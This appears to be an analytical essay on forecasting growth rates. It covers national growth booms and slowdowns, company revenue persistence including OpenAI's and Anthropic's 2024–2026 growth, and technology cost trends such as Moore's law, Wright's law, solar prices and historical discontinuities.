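| Sierra Leone | 1999– | 11, unfinished | 6.1% | – |
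| South Korea | 1982–91 | 9 | 8.4% | 4.4% |
| Malaysia | 1970–79 | 9 | 7.7% | 1.5% |
| Portugal | 1964–73 | 9 | 7.1% | 1.7% |
| Malaysia | 1987–96 | 9 | 6.7% | 2.1% |
| Paraguay | 1971–80 | 9 | 6.2% | 0.7% |
| Cyprus | 1975–84 | 9 | 6.0% | 3.8% |
| Angola | 2001– | 9, unfinished | 9.2% | – |
| Gabon | 1968–76 | 8 | 9.3% | −2.7% |
| Jordan | 1974–82 | 8 | 8.2% | −4.4% |
| Morocco | 1960–68 | 8 | 7.3% | 3.9% |
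| Botswana | 1982–90 | 8 | 6.7% | 2.8% |
| Ecuador | 1970–78 | 8 | 6.6% | −0.4% |
| Thailand | 1987–95 | 8 | 6.5% | 1.9% |
| Dominican Republic | 1968–76 | 8 | 6.3% | 1.0% |
| Trinidad and Tobago | 2002– | 8, unfinished | 9.8% | – |
| Laos | 2002– | 8, unfinished | 7.6% | – |
| India | 2002– | 8, unfinished | 6.3% | – |

The median episode lasted nine years. Of the 21 that had finished, 19 ended in a slowdown and two, South Korea's in 1982 and China's in 1991, ended in even faster growth. Median growth in the next episode was 2.1%, about the world average, and the median change was a slowdown of 4.65 percentage points. A lower threshold of 4% growth gives 70 episodes. Their median length was also nine years, and median growth afterwards was 1.85%.

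This looks like a complete return to the mean, but in the regressions on decades, fast growers kept a third or more of their lead. One reason for the difference is that the 2.1% covers only countries whose boom had already ended, and a forecaster doesn't know when a boom will end. Hausmann and colleagues avoided this problem by following 69 accelerations for a fixed ten years after the initial eight-year window, whether or not growth had slowed. Output per person grew by at least 2% a year in 37 cases, grew more slowly in 16, and shrank in 16.

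The eight-year minimum affects the median length. Seventeen of the 28 episodes lasted eight or nine years, at or just above the minimum. A six-year boom is either missed or averaged with the slower years around it. Grinis used a five-year minimum and found that the median episode, counting fast and slow ones together, lasted about seven years in developing countries and 18 in developed countries.

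The median of nine years also counts seven unfinished episodes at their length so far, which biases it downward. Survival analysis has a standard correction for this, designed for medical studies in which some patients are still alive at the end. It counts each unfinished episode as at risk of ending until its last observed year, then drops it from the calculation. With this correction, the 28 episodes give an even chance of lasting beyond nine years and about a 40% chance of lasting beyond eleven, so the unfinished episodes make little difference to the median.

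### Taiwan, South Korea and China

South Korea's two episodes form a single run of 29 years with growth above 6%, and China's form one of 33 years that was still going in 2010. Taiwan's boom lasted 32 years. None of the other 23 booms lasted more than 15 years.

Pritchett and Summers point out that China's boom had already lasted three times as long as a typical one, but the long booms are evidence against concluding that its end was overdue. In *What Makes Growth Sustained?*, Berg, Ostry and Zettelmeyer (2006) studied a broader set of "growth spells", which begin with an acceleration to at least 2% growth and end when growth drops below 2%. They mostly found that the risk of a spell ending was highest early on and then declined. This would happen if countries differ in the lasting part of their growth, because the spells of countries that were merely lucky would end first. Twenty years of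 fast growth is much better evidence of lasting strengths than eight. When Taiwan and South Korea slowed down, they still grew at 3.5% and 4.4%, well above the average.

Three cases from one region can't support a precise estimate, though, and even China's run depends on the method. It breaks up under Grinis's shorter minimum duration and newer data, which show growth of only 2.2% a year in the late 1980s and 4.4% in the late 1990s.

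### Hard and soft landings

Berg and colleagues found that growth spells in rich countries and emerging Asia usually ended gently, with growth afterwards averaging between −1% and 3%. In sub-Saharan Africa, growth afterwards averaged between −3% and −6%. African countries started growth spells about as often as others did, but theirs were much shorter.

Political upheaval is a plausible cause of hard landings, though regression to the mean makes it look more harmful than it is. Pritchett and Summers list 22 large transitions to democracy in countries with above-average growth. Growth slowed in the following decade in every case except South Korea's, and the average fell from 4.8% to 1.3%. They present this as a risk for China. But countries growing faster than average would have slowed down anyway. With a persistence coefficient of 0.3 and a mean of 2%, the forecast for a country growing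 at 4.8% is 2.8%. Regression to the mean alone would therefore account for about 2 of the 3.5 percentage points.

### Is there a middle-income trap?

In *When Fast Growing Economies Slow Down* (2011), Eichengreen, Park and Shin studied cases in which growth per person had averaged at least 3.5% a year for seven years and then dropped by at least 2 percentage points. These slowdowns tended to come at an income of around $17,000 per person in 2005 prices, which they expected China to reach by 2015 or soon after. With newer data, in *Growth Slowdowns Redux* (2013), they found two clusters instead, at $10,000–11,000 and $15,000–16,000, and concluded that growth may slow in steps.

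Fast-growing countries reach middle income sooner or later, so testing whether middle income raises the risk of a slowdown requires comparing countries that are growing equally fast. Pritchett and Summers used a country's income and its earlier growth to estimate the probability that it was at or near the start of a slowdown in a given year.

| | At China's 2011 income ($7,110) | At $20,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
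| Country with average growth | 4.5% | 5.7% |
| Country with China's growth | 14.4% | 15.7% |

Moving from average growth to China's growth raises the risk from 4.5% to 14.4%, a factor of 3.2, while moving from China's income to the income level with the highest risk adds just over 1 percentage point. Grinis's estimates are similar. Each extra percentage point of growth raised the risk of a downward shift by more than 20%, which compounds to about three times the risk for a country growing six points faster than average (1.2⁶ ≈ 3). The two studies use similar rules and overlapping data, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation.

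Fast growth predicts slowdowns partly because of how these studies define a slowdown. A country growing at 2% has to start shrinking to register a 3-point slowdown, while a country growing at 8% only has to fall to 5%. Still, regression to the mean and the middle-income trap have different implications for India. With less than a tenth of US income per person, India was too poor for a middle-income trap, but its fast growth alone put it at risk of a slowdown.

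### Abrupt endings and wide forecasts

Pritchett and Summers conclude that slowdowns are more often sudden and large than gradual and small. This result is partly due to the methods. Fitting a flat average to each episode turns a slow decline into a single step, and the size rule excludes most reversals smaller than 3 points. In the table, 18 of the 19 slowdowns are larger than 3 points, as we would expect from that rule. China's slowdown has been fairly gradual so far, with growth of 6.8% a year from 2008 to 2015 in Grinis's data and about 5.5% over 2013–23.

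But some endings were abrupt by any measure, including Brazil's in 1980 and Jordan's in 1982. A forecast based on regression to the mean doesn't show whether growth will end this way. If it predicts average growth of 5% over the next decade, that could mean steady growth of 5%, or five more years at 8% followed by five at 2%. The difference matters to a government planning its budget or a company building a factory.

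The episodes also suggest that a bell curve around the forecast understates the chance of a collapse. Suppose a country has been growing at 5.3%, the median among the accelerations listed in the 2004 version of *Growth Accelerations*. The regression forecast is 3.0%, and a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.9 points gives about a 6% chance that output per person shrinks over the next decade. Output per person shrank in the decade after 16 of the 69 accelerations (23%) that Hausmann and colleagues followed. Many of those decades included the oil shocks of the 1970s or the debt crises of the 1980s, so 23% is probably too high for ordinary times. But a forecaster in 1975 would not have known that the debt crises were coming, and a forecast range has to allow for such shocks.

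## Fast-growing companies, including AI companies

Young companies often grow much faster than any country ever has, so the record of national growth may be a poor guide to a business that has just tripled its sales. The evidence suggests that companies' sales growth persists somewhat less than national growth, and their profit growth hardly at all, even though a good product can sell for years.

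### Runs of good years

*The Level and Persistence of Growth Rates* (Chan, Karceski and Lakonishok, 2003) covers American listed companies from 1951 to 1998, about 2,900 in an average year. Because a single unusual year can dominate a company's average growth, the paper counts runs of above-median growth instead. A company has a five-year run if its growth per share beats that year's median five years in a row. If growth in one year carried no information about the next, 0.5⁵, or 3.1%, of companies would have such a run.

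| Beat the median every year for | Sales | Operating income | Net income | Expected by chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 years | 16.9% | 13.0% | 12.2% | 12.5% |
| 5 years | 6.3% | 3.6% | 3.0% | 3.1% |
| 10 years | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.1% |

Five-year runs of above-median sales growth were twice as common as chance would produce, while such runs in net income growth were no more common than chance. Among companies whose net income growth had beaten the median for three years, 12.5% beat it for another three years, exactly the chance rate. For sales growth, the figure was 22.8%. Chan and colleagues' explanation is that a company can keep sales growing by opening stores or cutting prices, but competition reduces its profits.

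*The Base Rate Book* (Mauboussin, Callahan and Majd, 2016) measures how strongly sales growth persists, using inflation-adjusted sales of the world's 1,000 most valuable listed companies from 1950 to 2015. The correlation was 0.30 between one year's growth and the next, 0.17 between successive three-year periods, and 0.19 between successive five-year periods. Longer periods average out luck, so the correlation should have been higher over them if companies' advantages lasted. It was lower, so those advantages probably fade within a few years. For countries, the correlation between growth rates in different recent decades was 0.24 to 0.36.

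### Size and survival

Growth also slows as companies get bigger, and very fast growth nearly disappears.

| Sales at the start | Median growth per year over 5 years | Standard deviation | Cases growing over 45% a year for 5 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Under $325 million | 11.2% | 21.8 points | 7.2% |
| $700 million–1.25 billion | 6.4% | 10.5 points | 0.9% |
| $4.5–7 billion | 4.1% | 8.7 points | 0.3% |
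| Over $25 billion | 2.0% | 8.6 points | 1 in 4,472 |
| Over $50 billion | 1.5% | 8.3 points | 0 in 1,810 |

Over ten years, 133 of 41,645 cases grew faster than 45% a year, and 122 of those started with sales below $325 million. Mauboussin and colleagues applied the table to Tesla, whose sales Elon Musk hoped in 2015 to raise by 50% a year for a decade, from about $6 billion. No company of that size had grown even 35% a year over ten years. Ten years later Tesla's sales were a little under $100 billion, which is growth of about 32% a year before adjusting for inflation. That was far below Musk's target, but about as fast as any company of Tesla's starting size on record.

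Survivorship bias makes these base rates slightly too high, because a ten-year growth rate exists only for companies that lasted ten years. About 1,265 of Chan and colleagues' 2,900 companies did. To estimate the effect, they compared these survivors with companies that lasted at least five years but disappeared before the tenth. In the later years, median sales growth was 10.9% among the survivors and 8.4% among the others. The bias is smaller than one might expect from the number of disappearances, because companies usually leave the stock market through a merger or takeover, and some of those companies were doing well.

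Survivorship also affects the choice of AI companies. People ask about the growth of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, because they have grown so much. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that every other company devoted to developing AI models had annual revenue below $1 billion when last reported, in late 2025 or 2026.

### OpenAI and Anthropic

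Most figures for the two companies are run rates, meaning recent revenue scaled up to a full year. The table uses estimates from the research group Epoch AI, where You and Bye work. Some of OpenAI's figures were obtained by subtraction.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Combined | Combined growth until the next date, annualized |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start of 2024 | $2.0 billion | $0.1 billion | $2.1 billion | 3.1-fold |
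| Start of 2025 | $5.6 billion | $0.9 billion | $6.5 billion | 4.7-fold |
| Start of 2026 | $21 billion | $9 billion | $30 billion | 7.5-fold |
| August 2026 | $40 billion | $65 billion | $105 billion | – |

The estimates are rough. Axios (2026) reported a combined run rate of about $120 billion in July. The table also overstates Anthropic's revenue relative to OpenAI's, because when customers buy through a cloud provider, Anthropic counts the full price as revenue, while OpenAI counts only its own share.

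Earlier companies offer few parallels. Axios' *Anthropic's unprecedented growth* (2026) cites Zoom, which roughly quadrupled its revenue during the pandemic from a much smaller base, and the software company Snowflake, which took a decade to reach $1 billion. Epoch AI searched for American companies that had gone from $10 billion to $100 billion in annual sales within ten years and found seven in fifty years, The Decoder reported. The fastest, Tesla and Meta, took seven years, while OpenAI was projecting about three years. These cases show how unusual OpenAI's plan was, but they can't be used to estimate its odds of success because they leave out the companies that reached $10 billion and stalled.

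In *Bayes and Base Rates*, Mauboussin and Callahan (2026) tried to estimate the odds of growth as fast as OpenAI has projected. In 2025 the company projected revenue of $145 billion in 2029, up from $3.7 billion in 2024, which requires growth of 108% a year. Among 18,897 five-year records of American companies with $2–5 billion in sales, none had grown that fast. When an event has never happened in N independent trials, a common rule puts the upper limit on its probability at 3/N, which here is 0.016%. But the records come from only 2,229 companies and cover overlapping periods, so they are not independent. Counting companies instead of records raises the limit to 0.13%.

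Mauboussin and Callahan treat such figures as a starting point for revision, and there was reason to revise them in the following months. OpenAI's run rate tripled in the year to August 2026. The company had also projected $200 billion in revenue for 2030, and to reach that from a $40 billion run rate, it would have to grow about 50% a year for four more years. The required rate is lower than before, but growth that fast is still very rare. Of the companies in the 2016 tables with sales above $25 billion, 0.3% grew faster than 45% a year for even three years.

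The companies' own projections have not been consistently too high. The Information reported that the two companies had "optimistically" projected combined revenue of $85 billion for 2027, and their run rate passed that level in 2026. In late 2025, OpenAI's chief executive hinted at revenue of $100 billion for OpenAI alone by 2027 (Ma, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI's revenue is 'well more' than reports*). In April 2026, however, Fortune (2026) relayed a report that OpenAI had missed revenue goals as its user growth slowed.

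### Tenfold or threefold?

Epoch AI calculated that since each company reached $1 billion a year in revenue, Anthropic had grown about 10-fold a year and OpenAI 3.4-fold. In the first quarter of 2026, Anthropic's run rate more than tripled, an annual pace of about 81-fold. In spring 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd thought there was too little computing capacity for that pace to last. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, he asked whether Anthropic's growth would stay near 10-fold a year, which would speed up the whole industry, or fall to OpenAI's rate once Anthropic had no more market share to take.

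The combined figures can't settle this, because combined growth would have sped up even if neither company's growth had. As the faster-growing company becomes a larger part of the total, the total's growth rate moves toward that company's rate. If the two companies had grown at constant rates of 3.4-fold and 10-fold a year from the starting levels in the table, combined growth would have been 3.7-fold in 2024, 4.3-fold in 2025 and about 5-fold in the first part of 2026. Constant growth at each company would therefore explain most of the 4.7-fold combined growth in 2025, but not the 7.5-fold pace of 2026.

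Better evidence came in November 2026, when Anthropic added third-quarter results to the prospectus for its stock-market listing. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reported revenue of $17 billion, up 47% from $11.6 billion in the second quarter, when revenue had grown about 144%. Revenue would grow about 35-fold in a year at the second-quarter rate and about 4.7-fold at the third-quarter rate. Of Todd's two possibilities, 10-fold and 3.4-fold annual growth, the third-quarter rate was closer to the second, which was OpenAI's rate.

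Revenue was still about twelve times the $1.4 billion of a year earlier. That increase includes the spring surge, so it is a poor measure of the current pace.

Regression to the mean made some slowdown likely after such an extreme quarter, but growth also fell below its rate before the surge. The reported figures imply that revenue was about $4.8 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and that it had grown by an average of about 84% a quarter over the two quarters ending then. The quarterly increase in dollars also shrank, from nearly $7 billion in the second quarter to $5.4 billion in the third.

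### Ordinary slowdown or scarce computing capacity

Anthropic may be returning toward ordinary growth, as large companies nearly always do. It had overtaken OpenAI, so it had less market share left to win, and competition was affecting prices. Price cuts on new model versions and contractual discounts reduced third-quarter revenue by about $600 million. Adding that back raises quarterly growth only to 52%, so lower prices directly account for little of the slowdown.

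The other reading is that customers wanted more than Anthropic could supply. The company bought computing capacity on short-term contracts that cost "significantly more" than its long-term ones, and largely for that reason went from an operating profit of $974 million to a loss of $567 million. A company would be unlikely to pay such a premium unless customers were waiting. The discounts fit this reading less well, because one might expect a company to raise its prices in a shortage. But newer models may be cheaper to run, and Anthropic may have agreed to the discounts earlier.

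The filing shows more clearly that cheap capacity was short than that the shortage caused the slowdown. Todd predicted roughly the same growth rate from his argument about market share, and a single quarter of data is not enough to tell which explanation is right. If supply was the limit, growth should recover as new capacity arrives. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought it would probably pick up in the fourth quarter. If demand was slowing, the new capacity will make matters worse, because Anthropic has committed to paying for computing while its customers can leave at any time, as Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*.

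"Ordinary" here can only mean ordinary for an AI company. Of companies with sales above $50 billion, 1.3% grew by more than 45% in a year, and Anthropic, with revenue equivalent to $68 billion a year, had just grown by more than that in a quarter. The forecasting formula gives little help so far outside its data. With a mean of 2%, a coefficient of 0.30 from the one-year correlation, and the past year's twelvefold growth, the forecast for the next year is 4.4-fold growth if growth is measured in percent, and 2.1-fold if it is measured in logarithms, which treat a doubling and a halving as equal and opposite. The two versions nearly agree for growth of a few percent, but for Anthropic they differ by a factor of two, giving revenue of $74 billion or $36 billion in the third quarter of 2027. Mauboussin and colleagues also capped the most extreme 2% of growth rates at each end before calculating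 the correlation, so a case like this had almost no influence on it.

You and Bye calculate that if AI revenue kept tripling every year, it would match the size of today's world economy in about six years. They don't consider this a reasonable forecast, but the calculation implies that within six years either growth must slow or AI must have changed the economy dramatically.

### Revenue as a measure of capability

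Todd calls revenue a favourite "benchmark" for AI because it is hard to game, since customers pay more only if they expect to get something for it. But revenue is price multiplied by quantity sold, and both can change while the models' abilities stay the same. If competition halves the price of a task and customers buy twice as many, revenue stays the same while AI does twice the work. A company can also grow by taking customers from a rival, so the companies' combined revenue is a better guide than Anthropic's alone. And when computing capacity is short, a better model may bring in little extra revenue until the company has enough chips to run it.

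Revenue also lags behind capability, since people take years to adopt a new technology. You and Bye expect that sales would keep rising for a while even if the models stopped improving. They also suggest that revenue jumps when a product becomes good enough for a new use. OpenAI's revenue went from $28 million in 2022 to an annual rate of $1 billion in 2023, after ChatGPT appeared, and then growth slowed to about threefold in 2024. The surge of early 2026 followed a similar improvement in coding agents, which are AI systems that write and test software largely by themselves. Each new use may follow its own S-curve, so a slowdown can mean that one use is maturing and the next hasn't arrived yet. In 2024, when OpenAI's revenue growth slowed, Epoch AI's combined index of benchmark scores started to rise faster.

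## Progress rates of technologies

The price of a transistor fell by about 40% a year for nearly four decades, while a typical industrial chemical got cheaper by about 7% a year. Fast-growing countries and companies usually slow to an ordinary pace, but a forecaster who expected the same of transistors would have been wrong for decades. Many technologies keep their own rate of improvement for a long time, so technologies are the reference class that best supports extrapolation.

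### Moore's law and Wright's law

Gordon Moore, a co-founder of the chipmaker Intel, predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. Researchers now use the name Moore's law for any steady exponential fall in a technology's cost:

cost after *t* years = starting cost × e^(−*rt*)

Here *r* is the yearly rate of improvement. If *r* is 0.10, as it has been for solar panels, the cost halves about every seven years.

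Wright's law, which Theodore Wright proposed in 1936 for aircraft, relates cost to experience instead of time:

cost = cost of the first unit × (total units ever made)^(−*w*)

Each doubling of cumulative production multiplies the cost by 2^(−*w*). The usual explanation is that manufacturers learn by doing.

Wright's law and Moore's law give the same forecasts whenever production grows exponentially. If cumulative production grows at a rate *g*, then *w* = *r* ÷ *g*. Solar production has doubled roughly every three years, so *g* is about 0.23 and *w* about 0.43, which means each doubling cuts the cost by 26%. The two forecasts differ only if production growth changes. If solar production started doubling every six years, costs would fall by 5% a year under Wright's law but still by 10% under Moore's law.

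### Testing the laws on past data

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues tested these laws and four others on 62 technologies with records of 10 to 39 years. For each past date, they fitted each law to the data up to then, forecast later costs, and measured the errors. Wright's law forecast best, with Moore's law close behind. The two were hard to tell apart because production had grown roughly exponentially in almost every case. A formula that combined both laws fitted the past well but forecast so badly that they dropped it. Errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between laws. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) also found that Wright's law forecast only slightly better than Moore's, and that the two were usually wrong in the same direction.

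Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, asked how large the errors should be. They treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift:

log cost next year = log cost this year − *r* + random shock

In this model a shock is permanent. If the price jumps one year, the forecaster starts from the new price and expects it to fall at the old rate, without waiting for it to return to the old trend line. The estimate of *r* is simply the technology's average rate over the past *n* years. If the shocks have a standard deviation of *K* and are independent, the error *h* years ahead has a variance of

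*K*² × (*h* + *h*²/*n*)

The first term comes from new shocks, which accumulate year by year. The second comes from error in the estimate of *r*, whose effect on the forecast grows in proportion to the horizon. With 33 years of data and a ten-year horizon, the bracket is 10 + 3 = 13. With five years of data it is 10 + 20 = 30, and most of the error comes from the estimate of *r*.

Farmer and Lafond made 6,391 such forecasts for 53 technologies, up to 20 years ahead, each based on only five yearly changes in cost. The errors grew with the forecast horizon about as the formula predicts, but were larger than predicted. The model fit well once it allowed years of faster or slower progress to cluster together.

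The forecasts improved when they used longer records, up to 16 years. This is the best evidence in the study that technologies have lasting rates, because old data would have made the forecasts worse if the rates had been drifting. Forecasts up to 11 years ahead were not clearly biased. Further ahead, progress tended to be a little slower than predicted, although few of the records were long enough to test this.

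### A ten-year forecast of solar prices

Farmer and Lafond applied the method to solar modules, which cost $0.82 per watt in 2013. Over the 33-year record, the logarithm of the cost fell by an average of 0.10 a year, with yearly noise of 0.15. The central forecast for ten years later is 0.82 × e^(−1), or $0.30. Allowing for runs of good and bad years raises the bracketed term in the formula from 13 to about 23.5, so the standard deviation of the error is 0.15 × √23.5 = 0.73 in logarithms. A typical error would therefore put the actual cost at about twice or half the forecast.

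| Years after 2013 | Central forecast per watt | 95% range | Chance that the price is above its 2013 level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | $0.50 | $0.20–1.25 | 14% |
| 10 | $0.30 | $0.07–1.26 | 8% |
| 17 | $0.15 | $0.02–1.13 | 5% |

On the world market, modules were selling for well under 30 cents by the end of 2023, so prices fell somewhat faster than the central forecast but stayed within the range. Steady progress still leaves a lot of uncertainty about the level a decade later, and a short record leaves far more. With only five years of data, and the same average and noise, the ten-year range would have been $0.04 to $2.45.

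The solar forecast, like Denmark's income, is a weak test of extrapolation against regression to the mean, because solar's rate of improvement was already near the mean. The 53 technologies improved by an average of about 0.11 a year, so both methods would have given almost the same forecast for solar.

### Why technologies persist and countries do not

Countries' growth rates have a persistence coefficient of about 0.3 because the lasting differences between countries are small compared with the effect of luck over a decade. For technologies, we can estimate the coefficient roughly from the progress rates and noise levels that Farmer and Lafond published. The rates of their 53 technologies have a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points a year, while luck adds variation with a standard deviation of 5 to 7 points to rates measured over ten years. That gives a coefficient between 0.8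 and 0.9.

Almost all of this comes from five technologies: transistors, memory chips, hard drives, laser diodes and DNA sequencing. These improved by 0.36 to 0.84 a year, while no other technology exceeded 0.12. Without these five, the standard deviation of the rates drops to less than 3 points, about what luck alone would produce, and the coefficient drops to 0.4 or less. Growth rates therefore seem to persist about as weakly among ordinary technologies as they do among countries. If one chemical's cost has fallen by 10% a year and another's by 5%, a forecaster should expect much of the difference to disappear. Farmer and Lafond always used each technology's own past rate, so their tests do not show whether moving it toward the average would have improved the forecasts.

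The same formula therefore fits both sets of data. The coefficient is high when a class includes products as different as computer chips and milk, and low when its members are similar. A technology's yearly rates also regress toward its own long-run average. Solar prices fall by about 10% a year on average, so that is still the forecast after a year in which they fall by 30%.

It is less clear why a few technologies improve so much faster, and Farmer and Lafond leave the explanation to future theories. One plausible reason countries differ less is that a country's output includes chips, chemicals, haircuts and thousands of other things, so very different rates average out. Another is that technologies spread across borders, which in the second theory of Easterly and colleagues gives all countries the same long-run growth rate.

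### Missing failures and growing effort

The technologies in these studies are a favourable sample. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 and dropped the 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen, including crude oil, corn and nuclear electricity, which had become more expensive by about 14% a year. A forecaster at the start of those records would not have known which technologies to drop. For several decades, American forecasters underestimated the cost of nuclear power by a factor of about three. The other technologies were in the database because somebody had kept records for years, which people seldom do for a product that fails early.

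Chemicals and metals make up 39 of the 53 technologies, and much of the chemical data stops in 1972, when the Boston Consulting Group published the book it comes from. The first oil shock came a year later and raised the price of raw materials for many of these products. The tests therefore miss a period in which the steady declines could easily have been interrupted.

Other technologies improved quickly and then stopped. The airspeed record rose through several generations of engines, but the last record in AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) is from 1976. According to Astral Codex Ten's blog post *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, the last type of engine reached its limit at about 3,500 km/h, and nobody had enough reason to pay for a better one. Each type of engine followed an S-curve, and the record kept rising only as long as new types replaced old ones. *Punctuated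 Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities* (2026) reports that Sood and Tellis (2005) studied 14 technologies and found that performance tended to rise in steps with long pauses between them. A forecaster who fits one S-curve to such a record may mistake a pause for the technology's limit.

Even a steady trend may depend on an input that cannot keep growing. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) calculated that doubling the density of computer chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. They estimated that research productivity fell by 6.8% a year (NBER, *Bang for the R&D Buck Is in a Long, Steady Decline*). If progress were proportional to the number of researchers, a workforce the size of the one in the early 1970s would now need about 36 years for a doubling that once took two. So anyone who extends Moore's law is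 also assuming that research effort will keep growing.

*Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) disputes the general conclusion. It found that American firms obtain more patents per unit of research spending than they used to, and that patents are related to productivity growth about as strongly as before. Average growth has nevertheless declined after accounting for patents. But a patent can protect a breakthrough or a trivial change, so more patents per unit of spending doesn't show that ideas of a given importance are as easy to find as before. The result for chips doesn't depend on patents, because Bloom and colleagues measured progress by chip density.

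### The solar slowdown that kept not arriving

Forecasters can also go wrong by expecting a slowdown too soon. A well-known example is the International Energy Agency (IEA) and its scenarios for solar power. In the main scenario of its 2018 outlook, the capacity installed worldwide each year declined from about 100 gigawatts to about 90 by 2035, according to pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018). The IEA counted 605 gigawatts installed in 2025, as pv magazine reported in *The world added 605 GW of new PV capacity in 2025* (2026).

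Other IEA outlooks besides the 2018 one also underestimated solar. *A quick investigation of solar PV projections* describes how the IEA raised its starting point each year to match the latest installations, then drew a nearly flat line. A study of every outlook from 1993 to 2022, which pv magazine summarized, found that projections of total energy demand were largely accurate but those for solar were far too low. This resembles the contrast between countries and technologies, in that a total made up of many parts changes slowly even when one part grows much faster than the rest.

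Assuming that installations would stay flat is a much stronger assumption than regression to the mean. Installations had been growing by tens of percent a year, and they would have kept growing even with a persistence coefficient of 0.3. The IEA's scenarios assumed particular government policies, so they were not quite forecasts, but many readers treated them as forecasts.

Extrapolation can also overestimate growth. In 2015, Farmer and Lafond extended the growth of solar energy and found that it could supply 20% of the world's *energy* by 2027. They contrasted this with an optimistic IEA scenario in which solar panels supplied 16% of *electricity* in 2050. Solar supplied just over 8% of electricity in 2025, and electricity is only part of energy use, so the extrapolation will be far too high. The IEA scenario now looks too low, since solar output more than doubled between 2022 and 2025 and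 would need to double only once more in 25 years to match it if total electricity use stayed the same. The outcome so far lies between the two, as it would if growth had partly regressed toward the mean.

Annual solar installations may have stopped growing, at least for a while. The industry group SolarPower Europe expects them to fall by 8% in 2026, the first decline in more than 20 years, according to pv magazine's *Global solar additions reached 664 GW in 2025* (2026). (SolarPower Europe's total for 2025 is higher than the IEA's.) The decline is due to a 24% drop in China, while every other region is still growing. Carbon Brief's *Why China's solar boom is slowing down* links the drop to a change in electricity pricing. Developers had rushed to finish projects before the old fixed prices ended, installing 93 gigawatts in May 2025 and only 14 in June. Comparing 2026 with the year of the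 rush makes underlying demand look weaker than it is.

The IEA's latest outlook projects 3.6 terawatts of new solar capacity between 2026 and 2031, according to *IEA forecasts 3.6TW of new solar PV by 2031* (Touriño Jacobo, 2026). Over six years that averages 600 gigawatts a year, almost exactly the 2025 level, though additions will probably vary from year to year. *Global Renewable Electric Capacity Additions Dip in 2026* (Industrial Info Resources) reports that additions of all renewables, about three-quarters of them solar, should dip in 2026 and then rise sharply over 2027–2031.

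Solar is famous because forecasters were so wrong about it, so we can't use it to estimate how often expected slowdowns fail to happen. A comparison of six energy technologies is slightly better evidence. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of the field, reports that expert forecasts and statistical models both underestimated how fast the costs of the six would fall. But because all six are energy technologies, a boom in one or two could have helped the others.

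Astral Codex Ten suggests using Lindy's law when nobody understands what limits a trend. Under this law, a process will probably last about as long again as it has so far. In its simplest form, a trend that has lasted *T* years has a chance of *T* ÷ (*T* + *t*) of lasting another *t*. A 30-year trend has a 75% chance of lasting ten more years, and a five-year trend has a 33% chance. The risk of ending was likewise highest early on in the growth spells that Berg and colleagues studied. The rule assumes that we come across a trend at a random point in its life, but people often start paying attention when the trend is most spectacular.

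### Sudden jumps and what follows them

The random walk with drift implies that after a sudden jump, progress continues at the old rate from a higher level. AI Impacts, a research group on the future of artificial intelligence, collected data that can test this. It looked for jumps in 38 technological trends and measured the size of each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. Ten events clearly brought more than a century of progress in at least one trend. They include the first transatlantic telegraph, nuclear weapons and the first intercontinental missile. Another 53 events caused smaller or less certain jumps.

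Of the 38 trends AI Impacts studied, 12 had at least one clear jump equal to a century or more of progress at the previous rate. Such jumps accounted for an average of 14% of a trend's total progress. AI Impacts chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so these figures are closer to an upper limit than to a base rate.

Progress often did not return to its old rate after a jump. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) found 15 trends in which the rate of progress changed sharply, and in 14 of them a change coincided with a jump. In some of the clearest cases, progress became many times faster.

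| Trend | Rate before | Rate after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Highest superconducting temperature (1987) | 0.41 kelvin a year | 5.7 kelvin a year |
| Airspeed record (1956) | 16 mph a year | 129 mph a year |
| Land speed record (first jet-propelled cars) | 1.8 mph a year | 164 mph a year |
| Books produced in Western Europe (printing press) | doubling in 104 years | doubling in 43 years |

Some of this association comes from the way AI Impacts measured jumps. When growth speeds up, the first points on the new path lie far above an extension of the old one, so they count as a jump even if nothing happened suddenly. The number of jumps also depends on the assumed path. Two measures of warship size had eleven and six jumps with linear or exponential extrapolation, but none with a curve that accelerates toward infinity. Grace also calls the link between jumps and growth rates a quick observation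 that needs checking.

The faster pace did not always last, and some jumps led to a standstill. The airspeed record rose eight times as fast after 1956 and stopped rising twenty years later. When Egypt's builders began their great pyramids, the world's tallest structure was about 13 metres high. The pyramids reached 146.5 metres within roughly a century, and nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years. The *Great Eastern*, a steamship about five times as heavy as any before it, lost money, and nobody built a larger one for about forty years. A jump is therefore a reason to widen the forecast in both directions.

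Jumps were more common in single features of products, such as a ship's size, than in measures closer to what people wanted. The 16 product features averaged 4.6 jumps each, and the other 22 trends averaged 0.7. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) gives a reason to expect smooth progress in fields where many people are already working hard to improve overall performance. Such performance depends on many separate problems, so a breakthrough on one either averages out with slower progress on the rest or leaves another problem as the bottleneck. The paper allows that a large enough paradigm shift could break this pattern.

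AI Impacts included two trends from AI and found no jump of ten years or more in either. The ratings of the best chess programs rose smoothly from 1984 to 2018. AlexNet, which won an image-recognition contest in 2012 and drew many researchers to neural networks, was only a few years ahead of the trend, although that trend had just two earlier years of data.

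## The measured pace of AI progress

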